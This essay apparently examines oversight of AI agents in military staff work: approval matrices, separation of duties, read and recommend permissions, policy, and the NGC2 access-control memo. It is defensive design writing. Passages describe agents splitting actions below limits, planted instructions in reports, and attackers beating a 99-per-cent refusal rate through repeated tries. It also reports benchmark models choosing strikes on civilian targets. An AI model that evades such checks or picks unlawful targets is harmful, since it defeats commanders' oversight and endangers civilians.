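| Small but irreversible: giving an ally the convoy's timetable | Logistics officer | Nobody approves action, but the chief of staff must release it | Yes, an officer trained in disclosure to allies | After one message to the named recipient |
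| Large but reversible for a time: sending the whole convoy by another road | Engineer officer for the roads, logistics officer for the plan | Commander, or chief of staff within his delegation | Yes, and the approver must not have prepared the plan | Two hours after the planned departure, if the trucks have not left |
| Large and irreversible: demolishing the bridge | Engineer and intelligence officers, each for one part | Commander, if a higher headquarters has given her this authority | Yes, with a legal adviser's review as well | After one use, or at a stated hour |

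Reversibility depends on time as well as on the action. The commander can turn the convoy round during its first hour, but the drivers may have no room to turn once they enter a narrow valley. A pending output can therefore need a more senior approver at 15:00 than at 13:00, so the system has to recalculate the output's row before anyone approves it.

The matrix also needs a safeguard against large actions being split into parts that each fall below a limit. Suppose the duty logistics officer may redirect up to 20,000 litres of fuel a day, and an agent proposes eight movements of 3,000 litres each. Each proposal is far below the limit, but together they move 24,000 litres. An agent that handles requests as they arrive will produce this pattern even if nobody intends to evade the limit. The system should apply the limit to the day's total and send the seventh movement, which would bring the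 total to 21,000 litres, to the chief of staff.

The model that wrote an output shouldn't also assign it to a row. Fixed rules can do most of the sorting, for example by placing anything with a foreign addressee in an irreversible row. An officer places any output the rules can't, and until she does, it needs the more senior approver. Staff will find this annoying on quiet days. If a headquarters finds half its outputs waiting in the wrong row, it should correct the rules openly rather than give duty officers a button that lowers the row.

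Expiry times matter because the reasons for an approval may stop applying. In the table, the commander's approval of the new route lapses if the convoy is still in its yard two hours after its planned departure. By then the enemy, the weather or the state of the road may have changed, and a fresh approval takes her only a minute. A commander might prefer longer periods to reduce the number of requests, but an approval with no expiry time would let an agent reuse it weeks later for a convoy she has never heard of.

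### Absence, shift changes and urgent decisions

Headquarters work around the clock, so staff work in shifts. In Isode's product, several users can share one role across shifts, so a message for the chief engineer reaches whoever is on duty. The role keeps its mailbox and rights when the people change. For acceptance and approval, the system has to store the person's identity along with the role. Otherwise, two engineers who share a role could each believe that the other checked the bridge.

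At a shift change, the incoming officer should receive a list of the drafts awaiting review and the delegations still in force. Drafts the outgoing officer has accepted stay accepted, because she checked them. If she has only half-finished a review, her successor has to read the draft himself. They should also record the time of the handover, so that exactly one of them holds the authority at any moment. A new commander should confirm or cancel her predecessor's delegations within a day or so, since the chief of staff's permission rested on the old commander's trust in him.

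If an approver is away, authority should pass to a deputy the commander named beforehand, and from there up the chain of command. It should never pass to whoever happens to be logged in or to the system itself. A setting such as "approve automatically if no approver is online" would give the system that authority, though it might look harmless to the engineer who installs it.

Isode lets an administrator cap the priority of messages that a role may send without a releaser, so more urgent messages are more likely to need one. The extra check is useful because urgent messages delay other traffic and tend to lead to large actions, so a wrong one does more damage. But review also takes time, so a releaser should be on duty at all hours, with few enough messages to answer each one quickly.

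Armies solved a harder version of this problem for the demolition of bridges. A commander may want a bridge kept open until the last friendly vehicle has crossed, but destroyed before the enemy takes it. Written demolition orders therefore state in advance whether the officer guarding the bridge may blow it up on his own initiative if the enemy is about to capture it. This lets the commander make the judgement while she has time, so that the officer only has to recognise when capture is imminent.

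An AI workflow can use the same method. At noon, the commander might approve an order for the convoy to take the eastern road if the southern one floods. When an officer confirms the flood at 16:00, the order goes out without further approval from the commander. This works only for conditions that somebody can observe. A condition such as "if the route becomes unsafe" would leave the decision to whoever interprets "unsafe", which could easily be the model.

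In an unforeseen emergency, the commander may again have to accept and approve a draft alone. The system should let her do so for reversible actions and send the entry to another officer for review within the hour. If she uses this route every night, the headquarters has too few reviewers or too many rows that require one.

### Separation of duties

Separation of duties forbids one party from both preparing and approving the same sensitive action. David Clark and David Wilson formalised it for computer systems in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military computer security had concentrated on keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error in their records. A company buying equipment would have different people authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise the payment, so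 that a clerk who invented an order could not also confirm that the goods had arrived.

Clark and Wilson separated protected data from ordinary input. Users may change protected data only through procedures that somebody has certified, and the system keeps a list of permitted combinations:

(user, procedure, set of data items)

A person then certifies that the list keeps incompatible duties apart. In the bridge case, the list would have an entry letting the engineer officer use "accept" on the summaries about roads and bridges, but no entry letting her use "approve" on them. Their model also requires a certified procedure to either convert ordinary input into valid protected data or reject it. An AI draft is ordinary input, however polished it looks, and acceptance by a named person is the procedure that converts it.

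Another of their rules bars anyone who can certify a procedure from running it. Applied to an AI workflow, the rule means the officer who writes an agent's instructions or sets its thresholds should not approve the agent's proposals. She would be checking the results of her own choices, and a mistake in her instructions would probably look correct to her.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes the same principle in its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Control AC-5 requires an organisation to identify and document which duties must be kept separate, and to define access permissions that separate them. NIST warns that violations can span several systems. For example, an officer might be unable to approve her own plan in the logistics application but able to approve it in the map application, so the headquarters has to check her permissions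 across all its applications together. A related control requires two people to authorise specified actions, but NIST cautions organisations to consider its risk where safety demands an immediate response.

Agents create a new way to satisfy the rule in name only. Suppose an officer asks an agent for a route plan, reads it and approves it. The log lists the agent as preparer and the officer as approver, but only one person took part. To prevent this, the system should treat an agent's work as the work of the person who set its task. If the matrix requires a second person for the convoy, the officer who prompted the agent counts as the first, and someone else must approve the plan.

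A headquarters might instead use a second agent to check the first. The second agent does not tire and can read every source, but its benefit depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. If each agent misses 10 per cent of errors and their failures are independent, both will miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 per cent. If they miss the same errors, 10 per cent will still get through, and the second check will raise confidence without catching anything more. Two agents built on one language model and reading the same reports are likely to be closer to the second case. A false report planted by an enemy can also mislead both.

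Using two different models or giving the checker separate sources would reduce this problem. But besides catching errors, an approval identifies a person who had the right to commit the brigade and can lose that right. The commander can question, retrain or remove an officer, and she knows this when she signs a plan. An agent has no authority of its own to commit the brigade and nothing to lose. A single administrator may also control both agents, which would give one person control over both the plan and the check on it.

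Dividing duties between two people can also fail. Clark and Wilson recognised that employees might conspire, and suggested choosing at random who performs each duty so that conspirators could not count on working together. Even without conspiring, two officers who read only the same AI summary may both accept its mistake. The second officer therefore needs access to the underlying reports, though whether officers use that access is a separate empirical question.

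A checking agent is still useful if it can hold a draft back but cannot advance it. It can compare a summary with the patrol's report, detect that "damaged" has become "closed", and send the draft back. It can also stop a draft or request another human reviewer. If it finds no errors, the draft's approval status does not change.

### What law and policy require

The best-known US policy on military autonomy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012 and underwent a major revision in 2023. It covers the design, testing and use of autonomous weapons, and of semi-autonomous weapons that engage targets an operator has chosen. DiNapoli points out that it explicitly excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems.

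He illustrates the gap with three technologies that the US military tested in 2020. TITAN, a ground station, combined data from many sources. Prometheus used those data to recognise threats and generate target coordinates. FIRESTORM then paired the targets with weapons. Together they covered most of the work between detecting a target and firing on it, but the directive governed none of them because none was a weapon system. Rosen and Anderson-Samways read the directive the same way in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

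Despite this omission, the law of armed conflict, rules of engagement and targeting doctrine still bind commanders, whatever software suggested the strike. US policy lacks a public requirement for the software itself and for the handling of its drafts. Classified rules may exist, and DiNapoli is careful to write only of "no public-facing governance" for systems that nominate targets.

Reports of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 drew attention to the phrase "inherently governmental function", which is much narrower in scope than a general rule reserving military decisions for people. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* explains that section 1654 forbids the Pentagon to buy missile interception as a subscription service, and reserves decisions to engage with such defences for federal employees or members of the armed forces. The section keeps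 contractors out of one kind of decision and does not govern how a government employee uses an AI draft, or fuel convoys. A headquarters could still reasonably copy the idea and exclude contractors from the approval column of its matrix, given how many vendor staff now support systems such as Maven.

Other parts of the 2026 act concern oversight of programmes. Section 1061 requires the Pentagon to report waivers of Directive 3000.09 to Congress, with reasons and expected duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Section 1533 calls for an assessment of major AI systems by 2028, according to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")*. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many of them meant to speed up adoption. Even if an assessment establishes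 that a model is fit for a headquarters to use, somebody still has to accept the individual drafts it writes.

Congress came closer to regulating decision support in its work on the 2027 act. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes the House committee version, which would have required guidelines for AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions associated with the employment of force", including planning systems. That would cover software such as Prometheus, but probably not a summary of a damaged bridge unless the fuel was for an attack. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved its own bill on 10 June 2026, with a framework that emphasises human judgement and ultimate human responsibility. The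 same text urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

Neither version had become law by 28 November 2026, when Congress was still negotiating a final text, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). The House had passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (Williams, 2026). *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, from War on the Rocks, reports that Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's bill the same month in protest at the war with Iran.

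Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026) on 2 June, and the Senate referred it to committee. The bill would let AI support analysis, prioritisation and recommendations but not "substitute for accountable human judgment" in high-consequence uses. Each such use would need an identified decision-maker, or a chain of them, with authority appropriate to the risk. These people would need training, access to the basis of significant outputs where technically feasible, and the practical ability to pause or override the system. An official at least as senior as an under secretary of defense or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve each use in writing before deployment.

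That written approval applies to the application, so an under secretary can approve a route-planning system for operations in January without approving any route it proposes in March. The bill is unclear about logistics. Its definition of high-consequence uses mentions "mission-critical logistics and sustainment", but its list of categories that the Secretary must designate does not, so whether planning a fuel convoy counts as a high-consequence use might depend on the Secretary's choice.

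British policy covers a wider range of systems. The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), applies to AI across defence, including decision support. It implements the ministry's ethical principles, one of which requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and defined means of human control throughout their lives. It also makes senior officers in the main defence organisations accountable for the responsible use of AI. The directive deals mainly with projects and systems, so a brigade would still need its own list of who may accept which drafts.

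International texts agree on general principles for military AI but do not set out approval procedures. NATO's principles of responsible use, from its 2021 AI strategy, require appropriate judgement and care and "clear human responsibility". The *Blueprint for Action*, endorsed by states at the September 2024 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), holds that humans remain responsible and cannot transfer that responsibility to machines. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) expressly includes decision support. It asks states to train the people who use or approve such systems to recognise their limits and avoid automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. UN General Assembly Resolution 79/239, of December 2024, affirms that international law applies to military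 AI throughout its life cycle. None of the four is a treaty, and none specifies whether a colleague's "no objection" counts as approval.

### Whether decision support needs rules of its own

Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, set out three options. Governments could add decision support to the international talks on autonomous weapons, start a separate process for it, or take no specific approach to it. They think the similarities and differences between the technologies could justify any of the three, and that the choice will depend on political and institutional will.

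Blanchard and Bruun note that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill immediately, whereas the same error in a decision-support system does harm only if a person acts on it. People who think existing responsibility suffices can point out that this person already has duties under the law of armed conflict. A commander who orders an attack based on a bad map is responsible for the order without any special law on maps. New rules would also have to define "decision support", and a broad definition could require a senior official to sign off on a spreadsheet. Some military lawyers add that letting AI nominate a target isn't inherently unlawful, since nomination leaves the decision open.

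This case is strongest for ordinary staff work, where a commander can see the options and has time to ask about them. It is weaker when "command responsibility" has its strict legal meaning. In international criminal law, the doctrine makes commanders liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. If a convoy drives into a minefield because a summary omitted a sentence, nobody has committed a crime, so the doctrine doesn't apply. The commander is still accountable for the loss in the broader military sense, so her superiors know whom to question afterwards, but that accountability doesn't give her the missing information before the convoy leaves.

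By contrast, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the person who formally authorises an action may have little real influence on it. Decision-support systems organise the choices before a person sees them, and their recommendations are hard to verify under time pressure. They want the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 so that a specific individual answers for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, operators carefully review each such target at every stage of the targeting cycle, and systems keep auditable logs. They also want mandatory legal reviews.

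Requiring review at every stage would take many staff. In the first days of the campaign against Iran, the pace was about 21 targets an hour. If AI had generated every target and staff had reviewed each one at the four central steps of the cycle, they would have had to complete 84 reviews an hour. At fifteen minutes per review, that would occupy 21 people without a break. A large headquarters could find that many reviewers, but a brigade could not, and it would either slow down or let the reviews become a formality. Supporters of the rule might answer that a force unable to review its targets at that rate should strike fewer of them. That is a serious argument for applying the rule to targeting, but a poor one for applying it to logistics, such as dispatching fuel trucks.

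DiNapoli would ask whether a person can understand and shape the system's outcomes, rather than whether a human is in the loop. That test suits staff work because it requires more than a click but doesn't require a person to intervene at every step. The commander in the bridge case meets it if she can see why the software recommended the southern road and can choose another, but not if she is given only one route and a button to approve it.

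On balance, a modest rule is justified for all decision support and a demanding one for the use of force. Requiring every headquarters to name who may accept, approve and release each kind of AI draft would take little effort, since formal messaging already works that way, and it would give existing responsibility a definite basis. A commander can issue such a list under her present authority, without waiting for Congress to finish its bill.

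## Separating permission to read from permission to recommend

A logistics officer can read an intelligence report on the southern road without feeling entitled to tell the commander whom to attack. He knows which subjects belong to his post, and a colleague would soon correct him if he forgot. An AI agent has no post in this sense, so if its account can open the report and write to the commander, it can advise her on anything the report mentions.

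### What each right specifies

A read right has three parts:

read right = (agent, data set, purpose)

For example, the permission (route agent, fuel reports, comparing supply routes) lets the brigade's route-planning agent open the fuel reports to compare routes, but not to work out which company wastes the most fuel.

A recommendation right has five parts:

recommendation right = (agent, subject, form, decision-maker's queue, expiry date)

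The queue is the list of items waiting for one person's attention. The form can be facts, unranked options or ranked options. An agent with a right to present facts may report that a culvert's load limit has dropped. With unranked options it may list the three passable roads, and with ranked options it may put them in order or single one out. The route agent might hold these rights:

| Subject | Form | Queue | Expires |
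|---|---|---|---|
| Supply routes inside the brigade's area | Ranked options | Logistics officer | 31 March |
| Condition of roads and bridges | Facts | Engineer officer | 31 March |
| Moving fuel between battalions | Unranked options | Logistics officer | End of the current exercise |

No row covers demolishing bridges, so the agent can't propose that to anyone. The agent also can't access the commander's queue, and its ranking reaches her only if the logistics officer adopts it in his own recommendation.

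Permission to read does not imply permission to recommend, or the reverse. An agent that searches intelligence reports for an analyst needs to read a great deal but has no reason to advise the commander. The route agent could rank roads from an accepted table of load limits and driving times without opening a patrol report. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) describes a related case he calls gatekeeping, in which an agent has no access to sensitive data but can approve someone else's access to them. Reviewers who check only which files each account can open would judge such an agent harmless.

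When a proposal arrives, the system compares it with the agent's rights and refuses it if any part doesn't match. The agent may not set the proposal's subject itself, just as it may not set the subject codes on formal messages. A template can enforce the proposal's form. If the template for facts has fields for place, time, condition and source but no free text, the agent has nowhere to write that the convoy should divert south.

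Strict limits could suppress a useful warning. Suppose the route agent finds two battalions reporting water in their diesel, but it is not permitted to advise on fuel. The headquarters could let every agent send facts on any subject to the duty officer, up to perhaps five times a shift so that this exception does not become the usual way to reach a decision-maker.

### How far an agent may read

An agent that works for several people should be able to open only what all three of these sources of permission allow:

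effective read right = agent's own grant ∩ user's access ∩ needs of the task

The symbol ∩ means the items the lists have in common. The user's access depends on clearance and on what Landwehr calls a specific, job-related need to know (*A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, 1981).

Suppose the brigade has three data sets: fuel reports (Fuel), the convoy schedule (Convoys) and reports from informants along the southern road (Informants). The logistics officer may open Fuel and Convoys, and the intelligence officer may open Convoys and Informants. The route agent's own permissions cover Fuel and Convoys.

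| User and request | User's access | Needs of the task | What the agent may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics officer: compare three routes | Fuel, Convoys | Fuel, Convoys | Fuel, Convoys |
| Logistics officer: list tomorrow's departures | Fuel, Convoys | Convoys | Convoys |
| Intelligence officer: compare three routes | Convoys, Informants | Fuel, Convoys | Convoys |
| Intelligence officer: check departure times against informants' warnings | Convoys, Informants | Convoys, Informants | Convoys |

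When the intelligence officer asks for a comparison of routes, the agent can't see the fuel figures, so it should tell her that the comparison is incomplete. A ranking that left out fuel without any notice would be worse than none. The rule has a real drawback when she asks about the informants' warnings. She may read those reports herself, but this agent may not, so she has to do the check by hand or use another agent with the right grant.

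An agent that inherits all of its user's access avoids this inconvenience. It also needs less administration and never opens anything its user couldn't open. But over the four requests, it could open two data sets each time, or eight in all, compared with five under the intersection. In two of the three additional cases, it could open the informants' reports, once during a routine question about roads. The resulting comparison might quote an informant, and the intelligence officer might forward it to a colleague who isn't supposed to know that the informant exists.

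Inherited access is riskier for an agent than for a person because the agent works faster. Landwehr observed that colleagues would probably notice someone leafing through every document in a safe, but a computer user might secretly browse all the files at or below his clearance. If an enemy has planted instructions in a report that an agent reads, the agent can do the same in minutes, even if its user means no harm.

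The list of what the task needs is the hardest of the three to write. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on one entry in GitLab, a service where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to reach that entry and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same entry, so the agent has to read it but no longer has to write. Clearing the agent's memory and working out fresh permissions would be secure, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the agent keeps its memory, the system has to set the new permissions while that memory still contains untrusted text. Christodorescu and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

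This problem is easier in a headquarters because most staff tasks recur. An officer can list the common tasks in advance, with the data sets each one requires, and a user with an unusual task can choose data sets from a menu. The agent should not make the choice itself. The system should also clear its memory between users, or the logistics officer may receive an answer containing what the agent read for the intelligence officer.

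The check has to run in ordinary software outside the language model. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that if a model correctly refuses unauthorised access 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1 per cent. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of getting through at least once.

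### The Army's 2025 memo on its command prototype

Separating permission to read from permission to recommend works only if the system can tell one user's access from another's. On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, chief technology officer in the US Army's information office, signed a memo about a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a platform that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, a defence company, was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing," Chiulli wrote, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025).

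The memo found that any authorised user could reach all applications and data, regardless of clearance or operational need, and that there was no log of what users did. Outside companies' applications ran on the platform without an Army security assessment, and one had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Chiulli also saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

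The Army replied that it had dealt with the problems. Leonel Garciga, its chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the assessment had helped the programme office and the vendor sort the vulnerabilities and "put mitigations in place" (Collins, 2025, *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*). Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its own platform. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, said the company had turned on features that its Lattice software already had but the initial prototype lacked (Washington Technology, 2025, *Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*).

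Luckey's account is plausible, and an early prototype is the right place to find such faults. His account also implies that soldiers used the platform before access controls had been added. An agent connected at that stage with its user's full access could have read everything on the platform, and the Army would have had no log of what the agent opened.

Mike Obadal, the Army's under secretary, objected to the way officials raised the concerns. "Writing a memo is not how we're going to do business," he said, and he wanted them to raise such problems in conversation. A conversation might well be faster, but it leaves no record for the next official to check, which matters when the complaint is that the system keeps no log.

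The Army has since described more checks. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that every application goes through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters the operational environment, and that Army Cyber Command has assessed the system's defences during testing. These checks mainly address flawed software, but even a flawless application can show a file to someone who shouldn't see it. The pressure to share data will grow. GovCIO Media's *Army Leaders Emphasize Data Security as Foundation for NGC2* quotes Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, the Army's deputy chief of staff for communications and networks, complaining that data was "siloed in all these different places". Separate stores are inconvenient, but they also limit who can see the data, so an army that merges them has to replace that barrier with explicit access rights. *Army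 awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that Anduril won a further five-year contract in October 2026, with a ceiling of $1.8 billion, to extend NGC2 to more units, beginning with I Corps.

### What Bell-LaPadula and Biba decide

Two classic models of computer security are relevant to these rights. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed one of them in the 1970s at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, as part of a US Air Force programme. Their model protects secrecy, and Landwehr's survey sets out its rules.

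1. Every subject, meaning a person or a program at work, has a clearance and a current level that may not exceed it. Every object, such as a file or a queue, has a classification.
2. A subject may read an object only if the object's level is no higher than the subject's current level. This is the rule against "reading up".
3. A subject may add to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the subject's current level. This is the rule against "writing down". To read and change the same object, the subject must be at exactly its level.
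4. Nobody may change the classification of an object while it is in use.

A level here consists of a grade, such as Secret, and any compartments, which are labels for restricted subjects. One level is at least as high as another if its grade is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments.

If the route agent works at Secret, it may read Confidential fuel reports and the Secret convoy schedule, but not a Top Secret plan. It may write a Secret summary, but it is not allowed to send the fuel depot a Confidential message, even if the message is only "good morning", because the security model provides no way to establish that the words contain nothing Secret. Landwehr considered this the model's main problem, since it forbids many operations that are secure. Designers work around this restriction by exempting certain "trusted" subjects, but the model includes little guidance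 on which subjects to trust.

None of these rules determines who may advise whom. A Confidential or unclassified program may add to a commander's Secret queue on any subject, so a weather program could propose blowing up the bridge without breaking a rule. Bell and LaPadula aimed to stop secrets from leaking to lower levels, and sending a bad proposal to a higher level doesn't leak any.

Ken Biba noticed that the Bell-LaPadula model neglected improper changes to information, and he designed rules for what he called integrity. An integrity level reflects how much damage an unauthorised change could do. His "strict integrity" policy reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules. A subject may read only objects whose integrity is at least as high as its own, and may write only to objects whose integrity is no higher than its own.

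| Model | May read | May write to |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-LaPadula (secrecy levels) | Own level and below | Own level and above |
| Biba, strict integrity (integrity levels) | Own level and above | Own level and below |

Biba also described a "low water mark" policy, which suits agents better because it lets them read doubtful material but then limits where they can write. Suppose the route agent begins at high integrity and reads the engineer officer's accepted summary. It then reads an anonymous text message about mines, so its level drops to that of the message and it can no longer write to the commander's high-integrity queue. The rule that a summary takes the least settled status among its sources applies the same idea to drafts.

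Biba's rules come closer to controlling advice. They would keep the weather program out of the queue if its integrity level were low, but they would admit a well-tested medical agent that proposed a convoy route, because its level would be high enough. Biba's integrity compartments, which separate functional areas, could keep that agent out if "supply routes" were a compartment. But an agent with enough integrity to report facts about roads could then also rank the roads, and its permission would never expire. There was also little experience with these policies when Landwehr wrote. The designers of two secure systems of the time planned to enforce strict integrity, but they had specified only three levels: administrator, operator and user.

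An access matrix is a simpler way to record the right to recommend. It is a table with a row for each subject, a column for each object and the permitted operations in each cell. Landwehr points out that its designers did not fix the set of operations. A headquarters can therefore add one called "propose" to the cell in the route agent's row and the column for the logistics officer's queue, with conditions on subject matter, form and expiry date.

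The matrix also has to be hard to change. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that when the rules for changing such a table are unrestricted, no general procedure can determine whether a given right could ever appear in a given cell. With simpler rules, this can be determined. In one family of models, a subject with a "take" right over another can acquire any right that the other holds. A supervising agent that can use other agents' accounts effectively has this power, so a headquarters should let only people grant rights and should not let any agent use another's account.

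### Classifying what an agent writes

An agent that has read several sources produces text with a classification of its own. As in the Military Message System, the starting rule is that the output takes the highest grade among its sources. It also takes all of their compartments:

grade of output = max(grade of source 1, grade of source 2, …)

compartments of output = union of the sources' compartments

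Suppose the fuel reports are Confidential, the convoy schedule is Secret, and the informants' reports are Secret with a compartment for informants. A comparison of the first two is Secret. If the agent also reads the informants' reports, the comparison takes on their compartment, and the logistics officer who wanted it can no longer open it.

As with draft status, the rule has to cover sources that the output never mentions, because advice can disclose a source that its reader isn't allowed to read. Landwehr describes work on "implicit" flows, in which a program's result depends on a secret value without copying it. An agent creates such a flow if it ranks the eastern road, which is the longest, first whenever an informant warns of mines. The ranking contains only the names of roads, but a driver who sees the longest road at the top can guess that an informant has spoken.

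Combining sources can also produce material with a higher classification than any of them has alone, so the formula gives only a minimum classification. Landwehr's example is a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", which could each be unclassified but might be Top Secret together. In the brigade, one company's fuel request reveals very little, but the requests of twenty companies might reveal where and when the brigade will attack. Landwehr noted that databases make the problem worse because one query can gather material that nobody could practically collect by hand. Agents add to the problem because they run many queries. A headquarters can list the combinations it already knows to be sensitive and have the system hold any output that uses one, but an officer still has to look for combinations that aren't on the list.

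The same applies to lists of permitted readers. Suppose the logistics officer, a transport clerk and the commander may read the fuel reports, and the logistics officer, the intelligence officer and the commander may read the convoy schedule. Under a strict rule, only the logistics officer and the commander may read a document drawn from both. Hinke and Schaefer considered this rule for a secure database and advised against it, because with enough sources the writer tends to be the only reader left, and if the writer is an agent, no human is left to read the document. A headquarters could apply the rule by default and let an authorised officer add readers after checking the text. Officers would need to add readers less often if agents read only what their tasks require.

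### Why advice needs a separate grant

A retrieval test measures whether an agent finds the right documents and reports them accurately. An agent can pass it and still give poor advice, because recommending an action also requires weighing it against the alternatives. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) similarly criticizes widely used tests of language models, which measure factual recall, reasoning and coding on tasks with correct answers.

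Drinkall's own benchmark, published in October 2025, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in simulated air conflicts. In each simulation, one model played six anonymous nations for 14 turns. Each nation chose three actions a turn from a list of 30. Half the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on targets with both civilian and military uses, such as a power station, and five on civilian targets, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten for each model in each of three regions.

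| Model | Civilian strikes per simulation (95% interval) | Simulations with at least one | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

The law of armed conflict forbids attacks on civilian objects, but every model chose some such attacks. If each nation took three actions every turn, a simulation contained 6 × 3 × 14 = 252 actions, and about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA 3.1's were civilian strikes. An evaluator who sampled a few dozen of its choices might easily have seen none. The average number of civilian strikes differed reliably, in the statistical sense, only between LLaMA 3.1 and Gemini 2.5, and the dual-use counts did not differ reliably between any models. The region made no reliable difference to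 civilian strikes.

Drinkall also gave each civilian and dual-use strike a casualty value based on past events, from 5 for a bridge on a supply route to 221 for a residential city. The average value per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. He cautions that these values allow comparisons between models and do not predict real casualties.

The study has clear limits, most of which Drinkall acknowledges. Half the actions on the list given to the models were strikes, which may have encouraged them to choose strikes. The models played whole nations, whereas a staff agent advises an officer, and no human players took the same test for comparison. The figures are very weak evidence about fuel convoys, and they don't describe the systems that armed forces use now, because the models were off-the-shelf versions from 2025 or earlier.

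The results still support two requirements for permission to recommend. Models that were similar in their strikes on dual-use targets differed in their strikes on civilian targets, so the permission should name the model version and lapse when the model is replaced. The models' choices also grew more harmful in later turns, so testers should run an agent for at least as long as staff will use it in one session.

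Drinkall also describes a different test by Mavi and colleagues (2025), who gave models openly unlawful targeting orders and recorded whether they refused. He argues that refusal is useful but may be insufficient. A model might refuse an order to bomb a hospital and still choose a doubtful target when it works through a long list by itself.

Even good advice takes up a commander's attention. If twelve agents each place five proposals a day in her queue and she spends four minutes on each, reviewing them takes four hours a day. She may also focus on what the agents raise and neglect matters that no agent has data on. Granting permission to recommend separately from permission to read lets the headquarters decide how many proposals reach her and on which subjects.

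Separating the two permissions also keeps proposals from bypassing the officer responsible for the decision. From the fuel reports, an agent in the logistics section could work out that a battalion will run out of fuel by evening and propose delaying its attack. But the operations officer is responsible for the timing of attacks, and she has to weigh fuel against the enemy's movements and the plans of neighbouring units. The logistics section can properly give her the fuel figure. If it sent a proposal to delay the attack straight to the commander, it would bypass her, and the proposal might look more authoritative than it is because its arithmetic is correct.

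### Advice that passes through another agent

Two agents can bypass the separation between reading and recommending even when each stays within its own permissions. For example, a search agent that is allowed to read intelligence reports but not to recommend anything might save its notes in a shared folder that the route agent reads. If the notes call the southern road "a death trap", the route agent may rank that road last in its recommendation to the logistics officer. The search agent has then in effect advised the officer.

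Parisel offers a way to find such connections before they cause trouble. For each agent U he lists the places it can write, W(U), and the places it can read, R(U). In simplified form, U may influence another agent V when

W(U) ∩ R(V) ≠ ∅

which means that U can write to at least one place that V reads. He also counts any direct line between two agents as running both ways, because even an agent that only receives tasks sends results back. Whoever owns the security policy then sets a threshold so that the analysis keeps only connections with a large potential effect. With ten agents there are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs, which a program can check in an instant.

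The method identifies routes that influence could take, but it can't establish that any influence occurred. Parisel illustrates it on an invented organisation, so its value in a working headquarters is untested. The basic check still takes little effort. When it finds a connection like the shared folder, the headquarters can require a person to accept the search agent's notes before the route agent may use them, or it can give the search agent its own right to present facts about roads.

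### Selection as a form of recommendation

An agent that only retrieves documents still chooses which ones to show and in what order. If the intelligence officer asks for reports on the southern road and the agent shows her 20 out of 900, with five about mines at the top, she will probably avoid the road even though nobody has advised her to. One could argue that reading and recommending therefore can't be separated, because anyone who selects the documents is already making a recommendation.

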